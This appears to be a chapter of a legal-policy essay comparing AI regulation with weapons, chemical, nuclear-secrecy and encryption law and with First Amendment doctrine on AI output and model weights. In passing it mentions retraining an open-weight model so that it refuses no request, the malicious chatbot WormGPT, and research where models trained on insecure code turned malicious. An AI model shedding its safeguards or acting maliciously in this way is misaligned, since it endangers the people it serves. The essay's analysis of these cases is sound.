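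These figures may exaggerate what small developers can do. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements behind the earlier estimate in small experiments and could explain only a small part of the gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. They concluded that small models had progressed far more slowly than people assumed. If so, a single yearly rate does not reliably predict what somebody with 150 chips can achieve.

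A small developer can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, and so benefit from computation that somebody else paid for. Or it can download an open-weight model, which needs no training. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that many models one generation behind the best were already free to download.

A regulator could change the threshold, but it may have reason both to raise and to lower it, and a single number cannot serve both purposes. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At a factor of 4.5, a developer that uses 10^26 operations now would use about 9 × 10^27 in three years, so a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models would have to rise about ninetyfold. To keep covering today's capability, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of 27,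 and it would then apply to anyone who could rent 1,200 chips, including universities and many ordinary companies.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that duties depend mainly on the developer's size, for example its yearly spending on AI research, instead of on the computation used for each model. A company that spends billions could not avoid these duties by training more efficiently, and a university would not fall under the law by accident. This fits the nuclear model quite well, since the NRC also licenses and inspects operators. But it would not cover a small group that cheaply reproduces an earlier result.

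Defenders of compute thresholds accept that limit but point out that the largest developers usually reach a new capability first. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that this gives governments advance warning. If a regulator tests the largest models and finds that one can help somebody make a pathogen, it learns of the danger before small groups can train an equivalent. On this view, regulators use the threshold only to choose which models to test, and they decide what to do next from the results.

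The warning helps only if the first developer keeps its model secure and the government uses the time. If the cost falls by a factor of three each year, the government might have three years before the cost drops from $140 million to $5 million. In that time it could require laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order, or tighten access to the pathogens themselves. These are physical goods, and the state already forbids private individuals to possess some of them.

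## Banning possession of weapons

An American who keeps the smallpox virus without authority from the federal health secretary commits a crime that carries at least 25 years in prison, even if he never means to use it. Congress could write a simple rule because almost nobody has a good reason to own smallpox. Most other dangerous things have some honest owners, so a ban on possessing them must either distinguish those owners from dishonest ones or apply to everyone.

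### The same chemical, lawful and unlawful

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that nearly every country has joined, defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless the owner intends it for industry, farming, research, medicine or another permitted purpose, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion.

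Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and factories now use millions of tonnes of it a year to make plastics. Whether it counts as a chemical weapon depends on what its owner intends to do with it. A plastics company may lawfully store tonnes of it, but a man who keeps one cylinder to release in a railway station possesses a chemical weapon. The quantity helps to show what the owner intends. A medical laboratory can justify keeping a few milligrams of ricin, a poison from castor beans, but not a few kilograms.

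The treaty also lists particular chemicals for inspection. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a model United Nations conference, describes those on the strictest list as having "little or no peaceful purpose". A country may still keep up to a tonne of them in total for research, medicine and protection against attack. The lists determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy. No Novichok was on the lists until 2020, but the treaty's general definition of a chemical weapon already covered them all.

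The Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, also requires governments to destroy any chemical weapons factory on their territory, whoever owns it. The convention binds states, so each country needs its own criminal law to cover private people. The US Congress passed one in 1998 that makes it a federal crime to develop, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon.

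The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar test of type, quantity and purpose, but no inspectors. The first American statute under it, from 1990, punished people who possessed a germ or toxin for use as a weapon. In October 2001, while investigators were looking for whoever had posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, Congress added a lesser offence. It is now a crime to knowingly possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies in the circumstances. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned to hurt anyone. Laboratories that study anthrax can still keep it, but they must register with the government, which also checks their staff.

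### A chemical weapon on a door knob

A definition this broad also lets prosecutors charge small crimes, as they did in the Supreme Court case *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband was the father of her closest friend's child. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical on Amazon, and spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob at least 24 times, hoping to give her a rash. The friend's only injury was a thumb burn, which she rinsed with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

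All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that states normally prosecute local assaults and that Congress had not clearly said it meant to take over those prosecutions. He wrote that the government's reading would make a parent who thought of poisoning the goldfish with vinegar guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that the definition was clear and covered Bond. He thought the majority had replaced it with a test that nobody could apply in advance, and he would have held that a treaty could not give Congress the power to punish her.

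Scalia read the statute's text more accurately, though Roberts was probably right about what Congress wanted. The decision also left Congress considerable room to legislate. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) points out that the justices did not consider whether the commerce power could support the prosecution, because the government had abandoned that argument.

The statute in *Bond* caused trouble because it defined a weapon by what it can do, without any minimum scale of harm. Its exception for peaceful purposes did not exclude petty crimes, because they aren't peaceful. A law against AI models "able to cause harm" would have the same defect. A threshold of deaths or damage, like the one in the October 2026 bill, largely avoids this problem.

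### Machine guns, bump stocks and kits

Congress began to regulate guns nationally with a tax. The National Firearms Act of 1934, a response to the gang shootings of the Prohibition years, covered machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and silencers. People could own them but had to register them and pay $200 on each transfer, roughly the price of a Thompson submachine gun. The Attorney General had doubted that Congress could ban the guns outright, and the Supreme Court upheld the law as a tax in 1937. In 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero for silencers and short-barrelled guns but still required owners to register them. Gun owners then sued, arguing that Congress could not use its taxing power to require registration when the tax was zero.

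In 1986 Congress closed the register to new machine guns, so civilians may own only those lawfully possessed before 19 May of that year. There are about 175,000 of these guns, and they now sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. Existing owners kept their guns, so Congress did not have to decide whether to compensate them.

The 1934 law defines a machine gun as one that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A semiautomatic rifle fires once for each pull of the trigger. An accessory called a bump stock lets the rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's finger and fire hundreds of rounds a minute. A gunman with rifles fitted this way killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017. The federal firearms bureau had told manufacturers that many bump stocks were lawful, but in 2018 it classed bump stocks as machine guns and ordered owners to destroy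 them or hand them in.

In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court voted six to three to reject the classification of bump stocks as machine guns. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the trigger of a rifle with a bump stock still moves once for every shot. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that this overlooked the shooter's action, since the shooter pulls the trigger once and then keeps pushing the rifle forward while it fires repeatedly. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with Thomas about the text but added that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no real difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He said the remedy was for Congress to amend the law.

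The government won the next dispute of this kind. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, dealers need licences, guns need serial numbers, and most buyers must pass a background check. Companies avoided all this by selling kits of unfinished parts for people to complete at home. But the 1968 definition includes any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire, and in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) seven justices held that it covers at least some kits. Someone who had never seen one before had assembled a working gun from it in 21 minutes. (Whether a person may publish computer files for printing a gun is a question about free speech.)

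Inventors could design around the 1934 definition because it describes a trigger mechanism. The 1968 definition describes what an object can easily become, so it covered a product that hardly anyone sold in 1968. A threshold based on the number of training operations has the same weakness as the 1934 definition, because a developer can get the same result by another method. Wording like "may readily be converted" would suit an open-weight model whose safeguards a user can remove with a little extra training.

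### The Second Amendment

*Cargill* and *VanDerStok* concerned only the meaning of laws Congress had written. Congress could have written broader laws, within constitutional limits. Those limits are much stricter for guns than for medicines or reactors, because the Second Amendment protects the right "to keep and bear Arms".

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court first held that the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms belongs to individuals, when five justices struck down Washington's ban on handguns. They decided that the amendment protects weapons in common use for lawful purposes such as self-defence, but not "dangerous and unusual" ones. They also accepted that governments could ban military rifles like the M-16, which can fire automatically.

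At first the ruling had little effect. Lipez (2025) notes that most challenges to gun laws still failed, as lower courts weighed public safety against the burden on gun owners and usually favored public safety. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), six justices ended this weighing. If the amendment's text covers what a person wants to do, the government must now show that its restriction is consistent with the nation's "historical tradition of firearm regulation". A gun owner can therefore win even if the state has proved that its law saves lives, whereas the explosives manufacturer under rational-basis review loses because a judge can imagine a good reason for the law.

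The Court has since said that a modern gun law does not need an exact historical match. *United States v. Rahimi* (2024) upheld, by eight votes to one, a ban on gun possession by people under certain domestic-violence restraining orders. No founding-era law was the same, but judges of that time could require people who threatened others to post a bond, and could punish those who menaced the public with weapons. The majority thought the modern law rested on the same principle.

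The government lost with a similar argument in the Supreme Court case *United States v. Hemani* (2026). Ali Hemani, a Texan who used marijuana about every other day, kept a gun at home, which federal law forbids unlawful drug users to do. Prosecutors compared the law with old statutes on habitual drunkards. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that those statutes had targeted people who could not manage their own affairs because of drink, and had usually given them a hearing first. The drug law disarmed Hemani automatically, without evidence that he endangered anyone. The Court ruled unanimously for him but left open whether the government could disarm a drug user it had shown to be dangerous.

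A week later six justices struck down a Hawaii law that barred permit holders from taking guns into shops and other private property open to the public without the owner's express permission. Justice Alito's opinion, quoted in Reason's *Supreme Court Begins Answering Lingering Questions About Constitutional Constraints on Gun Control* (2026), relied on the common-law rule that anyone may enter such places unless the owner forbids it.

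These decisions dealt with who may have a gun and where they may carry it. Joseph Blocher, a law professor at Duke University, told Newsweek that the cases on the AR-15, a semiautomatic rifle, are the first in which the Court has really engaged with which weapons the amendment protects (Gooding, 2026, *Supreme Court to decide whether AR-15 bans violate Second Amendment*). Connecticut widened its ban on such rifles after the 2012 massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School, where a gunman with one fired 154 shots in under five minutes and killed 26 people, 20 of them young children. Cook County, which includes Chicago, has a similar ban. The Court heard challenges to both on 2 December 2026 and should rule by early July 2027.

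The challengers argue that the rifle is in common use. Freedom Bunker's *Gun Grabbers Panic* (2026) reports that a Harvard study counted more than 21 million such rifles in private hands, and Reason puts the number above 30 million. Both outlets favour gun owners, but the rifle is common by either figure. Connecticut's lawyer, Elizabeth Prelogar, replied that governments had long banned commonly owned weapons, including Bowie knives and trap guns, because they were unusually dangerous. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the same reasoning would seem to allow bans on semiautomatic handguns, which *Heller* protects. But she and Justice Elena Kagan showed interest in letting states regulate the rifles heavily without banning them, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans*.

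Gorsuch raised the concern that, under the common-use test, a legislature may lose the power to ban a weapon if it does not act before the weapon becomes popular. The test is also partly circular, since machine guns are unusual today largely because Congress taxed them in 1934 and closed the register in 1986. If a state waits for evidence of harm, as Thierer would advise, the Constitution may by then forbid the ban.

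### Whether AI could count as arms

That rule would matter greatly to AI companies if the Second Amendment covered their models, because hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots. The most serious argument for extending the amendment to new technologies is Terzian's *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms*, which challenges the view that it protects only weapons a person can carry by hand. The paper concludes that robotic weapons are not yet "arms" but that nothing in the law prevents them from becoming so. AmmoLand's *Where's My EMP Rifle?* (2025) makes a cruder case for future weapons that could disable robots, relying on the Supreme Court's statement that the amendment covers bearable arms, "even those that were not in existence at the time of the founding".

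The Court's statement means that a weapon cannot be excluded merely because it is new, so a gun with AI aiming software might well qualify as an arm. That does not mean the software would qualify on its own. *Heller* relied on eighteenth-century dictionaries, which defined "arms" as weapons of offence or armour of defence. A general-purpose model can help someone plan an attack, but so can a telephone, which is not considered an arm. Some lawyers have argued more plausibly that encryption software is an arm, because the US government once classed it as a munition for export purposes. But export lists reflect what a government wants to keep from foreigners, and they cannot determine what the Constitution protects at home.

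A frontier developer that won the argument would still be subject to regulation. *Heller* described conditions on the commercial sale of arms as presumptively lawful, and *Bruen* left in place the licences that states grant to anyone who meets fixed criteria.

### How common the lawful uses are

Whatever the constitutional position, a state can most easily justify banning possession of a weapon when almost every use of it is unlawful. The more people use the weapon for ordinary lawful purposes, the more a ban burdens them and the harder it is to defend. American law roughly follows this pattern.

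| Thing | Ordinary lawful use | Rule on private possession |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Almost none | A crime without federal authority |
| Anthrax bacteria | Research on vaccines and treatments | Lawful for registered laboratories |
| Machine gun | Collecting and target shooting by a few | Lawful only for guns in lawful possession before May 1986 |
| AR-15 | Target shooting, hunting, self-defence | Lawful in most states |
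| Phosgene | Making plastics | Lawful, with safety rules, unless the purpose is harmful |

A general-purpose AI model is closest to phosgene. People use it to write letters, fix software and do their homework, and a ban on possession would punish all of them for what a few might do. Rules on makers and sellers, and punishment for harmful purposes, are easier to justify.

Counting lawful uses, however, ignores how much harm a rare unlawful use can do. Suppose 500 million people use an AI model and 50 of them want to commit mass murder. If the model tells those 50 little that they couldn't find in a library, the state can leave it unrestricted and rely on the police. If it could guide each of them through making a pathogen, the 499,999,950 harmless users would not be a good enough reason to leave it unrestricted. Most users of anthrax are also honest, and the state still makes them register.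 Common lawful use is therefore a reason to prefer a licence to a ban, but the licence may have to be very strict. Unlike a rifle maker, an AI developer can also try to remove the dangerous ability and keep the rest.

A model sold for one harmful purpose is much easier to ban. In 2023 a seller on a hacking forum offered a chatbot called WormGPT as a tool for writing fraudulent emails and malicious software. The federal wiretapping law of 1968 already makes it a crime to manufacture, sell or possess a device knowing that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. An ordinary telephone that can record a call remains lawful. A statute could similarly forbid models whose design makes them primarily useful for fraud or for building weapons, and prosecutors could often use the seller's own advertisements to prove that a model fits this description.

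Altered models are harder to judge. Suppose a hobbyist retrains an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses any request. It may now help a bomb-maker, but it can still do everything it did before, so it is not primarily useful for crime. Under the general-purpose criterion, whether he may keep it would then depend on his intent. With chemicals, prosecutors can often infer intent from the amount, since nobody needs kilograms of ricin for medical research. One copy of a model is enough for any purpose, so prosecutors would have to rely on the material he used to retrain it or on his messages to other people. If charged with possessing the model, he would also argue that a computer file is information rather than a weapon.

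## When the dangerous thing is information or code

A hobbyist who says his altered AI model is only information has a stronger argument against restriction than a gun owner or a chemist does. If the state seizes a cylinder of phosgene, the owner can no longer use it, but if it seizes a written recipe for the gas, anyone who has already copied the recipe still has it. An order against one publisher also doesn't stop someone else from working out the recipe independently. The state has to prevent the first publication or accept that the information will be available.

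American law makes it hard for the state to stop the publication of dangerous information or code. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press", and courts apply it to the states as well as to Congress. Courts therefore give a law requiring a licence to publish none of the deference they give a law requiring a licence to run a factory.

### How courts test limits on speech

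A prior restraint is an official order or licence requirement that stops expression before publication. Courts dislike it more than punishment afterwards, because a censor can suppress things that no jury would have condemned, and the public never learns what it missed. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court overturned an order that had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper, but said a government could block publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost six to three. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed such an order only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Later courts have treated his phrase as the test.

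For other laws, courts ask whether the restriction depends on what the speaker says. A content-based law singles out a subject or message and usually has to pass strict scrutiny. In *Governing AI R&D*, an analysis of how American courts might treat AI laws, Mark and Scher (2025) give the example of a state ban on pictures of cannabis in public service announcements. A ban on all public service announcements on local television after 10 p.m. would be content-neutral and face only intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important aim and fit that aim reasonably well.

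Some laws regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1968 because the government wanted people to keep their cards for administrative reasons, which had nothing to do with the message of burning one. The test it applied is much like intermediate scrutiny.

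The requirements for licensing speech come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, and the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the censors could delay a film for months. It held that a censor may delay speech only for a short, fixed time and must go to court to prove that the speech is unlawful, and that a court must review the censor's decision promptly. Other cases add that the law must give officials clear standards. The FDA can take as long as it needs to review a drug, and the company must prove that the drug should be approved, so a similar approval system for speech would be unconstitutional.

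### The hydrogen bomb article

The Atomic Energy Act contains the broadest American rule on dangerous information. It defines as "Restricted Data" all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing material for them, and on using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. Even a bomb design that a physicist worked out on her own would be Restricted Data, and the Act would forbid her to disclose it if she had reason to believe that this would injure the United States or help a foreign country.

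In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy a draft article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked whether it was accurate. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The department offered to help rewrite the secret parts. The magazine declined, and the government sued.

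*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), decided in the Western District of Wisconsin, stopped the magazine from publishing those parts. Judge Robert Warren conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and build one sooner. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and not covered by a specific statute. He also saw no reason the public needed technical details to debate nuclear secrecy.

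Warren mainly argued from what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct him, whereas wrongly letting it publish might result in nuclear war. This is close to Gardiner's rule of choosing the least bad worst outcome, and it has the same weakness, because a judge who reasons this way can suppress almost anything if the imagined disaster is big enough. Stewart's test asks whether publication will *surely* cause direct and immediate damage. Warren said that his case met the test, but he found that the article "could" help some country get the bomb sooner, and that country would still have had to build it and use it.

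The order did not last long. By suing, the government had confirmed that Morland's design was largely right. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, worked out much of the same information and put it in a long letter to a senator, which a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed that September. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* recounts that the government then dropped the case and the magazine ran the article in November. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in one word in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

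Warren rightly wrote that delay alone can matter with weapons of mass destruction, but his order held up publication for only about six months. No higher court ever decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Mark and Scher explain that cases are so rare because the government may have to reveal more secrets in court to prosecute a leak.

### Encryption code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, because the software would make foreign armies and terrorists harder to spy on. Posting the software on the internet counted as exporting it.

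Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked whether he could publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the program, for a scientific paper describing it and for instructions in plain English. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one.

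Their reasoning depended on the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read. A computer translates it into object code, which the machine can run but people can hardly read. Judge Betty Fletcher found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that code also makes a computer do something. Fletcher answered that this did not remove its protection, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that would not allow the government to license conversation.

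The licensing scheme fell well short of the *Freedman* requirements. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost no standard to follow. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who was refused could not challenge the decision in court.

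The government lost partly because it did not claim that publishing the code would directly and immediately endanger the country, and did not seriously dispute that cryptographers use source code to express ideas. Its own rules also let anyone export the same code printed on paper. When Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his students, officials told him that he could send a printed chapter of his textbook abroad but would need a licence for an electronic copy containing the controlled code. The distinction was close to useless because printed code could be turned back into a working program. In the mid-1990s, supporters of an encryption program called PGP published its source code as a book, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer.

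Junger lost at trial because the judge thought source code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit reversed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), adopting a more moderate rule than Bernstein's. It held that source code is speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that courts should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for controlling it. That meant intermediate scrutiny, under which the government could win by showing that the harm was real.

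Neither case produced a final answer. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel of its judges could rehear the case, so other courts may find the opinion persuasive but are not bound by it. In January 2000 the government let people publish encryption source code online if they notified officials. The larger panel never ruled, and the Sixth Circuit sent Junger's case back to the trial court to consider the new rules. Phones and web browsers now come with strong encryption. Bernstein and Junger won in practice, though the government changed its policy for commercial as well as legal reasons.

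### Files for printing a gun

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, published files in May 2013 that let a 3D printer make most of a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department told the company to take the files down while the department decided whether they needed an export licence. People had downloaded them about 100,000 times by then. The company complied and later sued.

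In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), two of three judges on the federal appeals court for Texas refused to let the company repost the files while the case continued. Without deciding whether the files were speech, they reasoned that if the files went online and the government later won, the files would stay online forever, whereas blocking them would harm the company only until the final judgment. This is Warren's disparity of risk applied to a much smaller danger. Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, thought the order was a plain prior restraint and that her colleagues had avoided the question they had to answer. She had the better argument, because if harm that cannot be undone is enough to delay publication, a court can delay any publication on the internet.

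In 2018 the government reversed its position and settled with the company. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. In 2020 responsibility for most such files passed to the Commerce Department, whose rules require a licence to post files that a machine can use directly to make the main part of a gun. An appeals court held in 2021 that Congress had left judges no power to review that transfer.

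None of this removed the files, which stayed on file-sharing sites throughout. The controls may still have done some good, because a search engine or large website is more likely to remove a file if publishing it is unlawful, and many people will look no further. Mark and Scher add that courts have more recently upheld restrictions on code for making untraceable guns, mostly because judges accepted the government's interest in what the code does.

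### TikTok and national security

The Supreme Court's latest major decision on speech and national security concerned the ownership of TikTok, a video app with about 170 million American users. In 2024 Congress barred American companies from distributing or hosting the app unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The government feared that China could force ByteDance to hand over Americans' data and could secretly influence which videos they saw.

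The Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and it treated the law as content-neutral because the need to protect data could justify it regardless of what the videos said. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government did not have to show that China had already taken data. The justices gave substantial weight to Congress's prediction that it might, since lawmakers dealing with national security often have to act on incomplete evidence.

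This helps a government that wants to act against AI before a disaster, but less than it may seem. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and depended on the app's size and its links to a foreign adversary. It also avoided resting its decision on the fear of manipulated videos, because that fear concerned content. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, doubted that the law was content-neutral at all. The decision would support a law that kept a Chinese company from running an American chatbot, but not one about what an American chatbot may tell Americans.

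### Whether a model's answers are speech

The dispute extends to the output of AI models, which is mostly words. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment usually protects this output, whether or not machines have rights. Companies train their models to answer in particular ways, so the answers partly express the companies' choices. Users have a right to receive information, and they also use the models for their own writing.

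Peter Salib, also a law professor, rejects this in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He thinks that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model answers. The developer did not write the rules that produce the answer, cannot predict it and may disagree with it, so the answer is no more the developer's speech than a child's words are her parents'. It is not the user's speech either, because people ask questions to learn things they have not already said. The company cannot claim it as a corporation either, because a corporation's rights come from those of the people in it.

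Salib thinks the First Amendment still limits regulation of AI models, but less strictly. He compares listening to a model to listening to a foreigner abroad who has no constitutional rights, and thinks the government would then need only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason to regulate the model. Where people use a model as a tool for their own writing, he thinks intermediate scrutiny would apply.

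Salib is right that a developer does not mean each sentence its model produces, but companies do decide a good deal about how a model talks. FIRE, which campaigns for free expression, argues in *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that their choices of training data, fine-tuning and standing instructions are protected. Listeners' rights are a bigger difficulty for Salib. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing for communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the readers' rights, regardless of whether the foreign authors had any. If a government could control chatbots for any legitimate reason, it could probably find one for stopping them from discussing subjects that embarrass it.

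Mark and Scher take a position in between. They expect courts to protect what a person produces with a model as that person's speech, but not to recognise the model itself as a speaker. This seems the most likely outcome, although it leaves open how much protection a model's answer has when the user only reads it.

The economist Bryan Caplan draws the most sweeping conclusion. In *LLMs and SCOTUS* (Bet On It), he argues that AI output is plainly speech, that existing models pose no "imminent" danger, and that almost all regulation of AI is therefore unconstitutional. He writes that the government has no more right to regulate AI than to regulate the New York Times, though he bets that the Supreme Court will side with the government. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, also argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, mainly because the government would otherwise decide what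 a model may output.

A reader replying on Caplan's page argues convincingly that even if an AI's output is speech, most proposed rules concern other things, such as safety testing, the handling of personal data, or discrimination by a company that uses AI to hire. Similarly, the First Amendment does not protect a newspaper from fire inspections. The reader also points out that the scholars Caplan cites for support made a narrower claim than his. Another reader notes that an AI agent that acts on its own, for example by moving money or breaking into a network, looks more like an employee than a book.

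Caplan is also wrong about imminence. The Supreme Court's 1969 rule about "imminent lawless action" protects people who advocate breaking the law, but courts treat detailed instructions differently. In 1993 a hired killer in Maryland followed many of the recommendations in a murder manual called *Hit Man*. The victims' relatives sued its publisher, and in 1997 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. The publisher settled and stopped selling the book, though copies soon circulated online. A 1999 federal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the teaching to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the pupil intends to use it for one.

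Those rules depend on what the speaker intends or knows, and an AI developer normally has no such intention. The publisher of *Hit Man* had agreed, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help murderers. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* recounts a suit by two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after trusting a published guide. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, for fear of silencing anyone who writes on a risky subject. A model that gives out instructions for a pathogen by mistake falls between these two cases. If its answers are speech, a law that requires it to refuse would have to pass strict scrutiny. The law might well pass, since few aims are more compelling, but the government would need a precise list of what the model must refuse.

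### What courts have decided about AI

Courts have not yet given a general answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, and let most of the case go ahead. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. FIRE reports that one tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In one, a widow claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband, and she is contesting OpenAI's free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

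Two 2026 rulings on social media suggest how these cases may go. In June, a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube, separating harm caused by a product's design from harm caused by its content (Mondaq, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). In August, a federal judge refused to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds for minors. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, he thought a feed that follows a user's own tastes was not the platform's speech, and compared it to a mirror.

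The distinction between design and content is easier to apply to a feed than to a chatbot. A court can ask whether endless scrolling harms children without reading any posts, but the content is most of what a chatbot company designs. California's new law on companion chatbots, most of which takes effect in July 2027, includes some provisions that look like design rules, such as a default limit of two hours a day for minors. But it also forbids "excessive praise or flattery", which a court can't assess without judging what the chatbot said.

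### Weights, training, tests and reports

Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not its weights (the trained parameters), which nobody reads. They compare weights to object code and incorrectly state that *Bernstein* denied object code protection. The Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code because the case involved none. In 2001 another federal appeals court treated a program for copying DVDs as speech even in object code, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the order was aimed at what the program did.

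Their conclusion about weights is still plausible, since even researchers who study a model's weights learn its behaviour mostly by running it. A court could accept that a developer who publishes weights may be contributing to science and still apply *Junger*'s intermediate scrutiny. The government would then have a good chance of winning if it could show that the weights help people make pathogens. Dealing with copies already downloaded would be a separate and harder problem.

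Training an AI model is easier to regulate. A company that runs 30,000 chips for three months is carrying out an industrial activity, and rules on its security or electricity use hardly affect speech. A law that told the developer which books or opinions to leave out of the training data would be content-based. A limit on the amount of computation is closer to the security and electricity rules, because it applies whatever the model learns.

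How much a safety test burdens speech depends on what a model must do to pass. If a law only requires the developer to run tests and keep the results, the burden is slight. If the model can't be sold until it stops saying certain things, the test controls its output. Mark and Scher accept that courts may see it that way. They also note that safety training can shift a model's political leanings, and that researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models sometimes became malicious on unrelated subjects. A developer could therefore argue that making its model pass a test for one danger changes what it says on other subjects. A test of whether a model can break into a computer avoids much of this problem because it measures an action.

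Compelled disclosure raises the opposite worry, since the government is making a company speak. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision on lawyers' advertising, the state may generally require businesses to give customers plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell. Beyond that, courts are stricter. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and dealt with hate speech and misinformation, because the reports forced them to take positions on disputed subjects. An AI developer's report of an accident, or of the computing power it used, is much closer to a plain fact. A duty to publish its opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe would be easier to attack. (Developers may also object that reports expose their trade secrets, but that is a claim about property.)

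### Licensing models and classifying research

If courts treat models as speech, requiring a licence to release one becomes a prior restraint. Mark and Scher think such a requirement could survive, and say the law should have clear standards and the *Freedman* safeguards. A law that a court found content-neutral might not need all of these. They advise lawmakers to assume strong speech protection and draft accordingly. This is sensible because ordinary fairness entitles a developer to most of these safeguards anyway, and they do little to hinder the regulator except slow it down.

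They are less persuasive about evidence. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful negotiation to groups it had listed as terrorist, although no attack was imminent. But the Court emphasised that the law covered only help given to those groups or under their direction, and that it left people free to say whatever they liked independently. A developer that publishes a model for everyone is more like an independent speaker than someone who trains a listed group.

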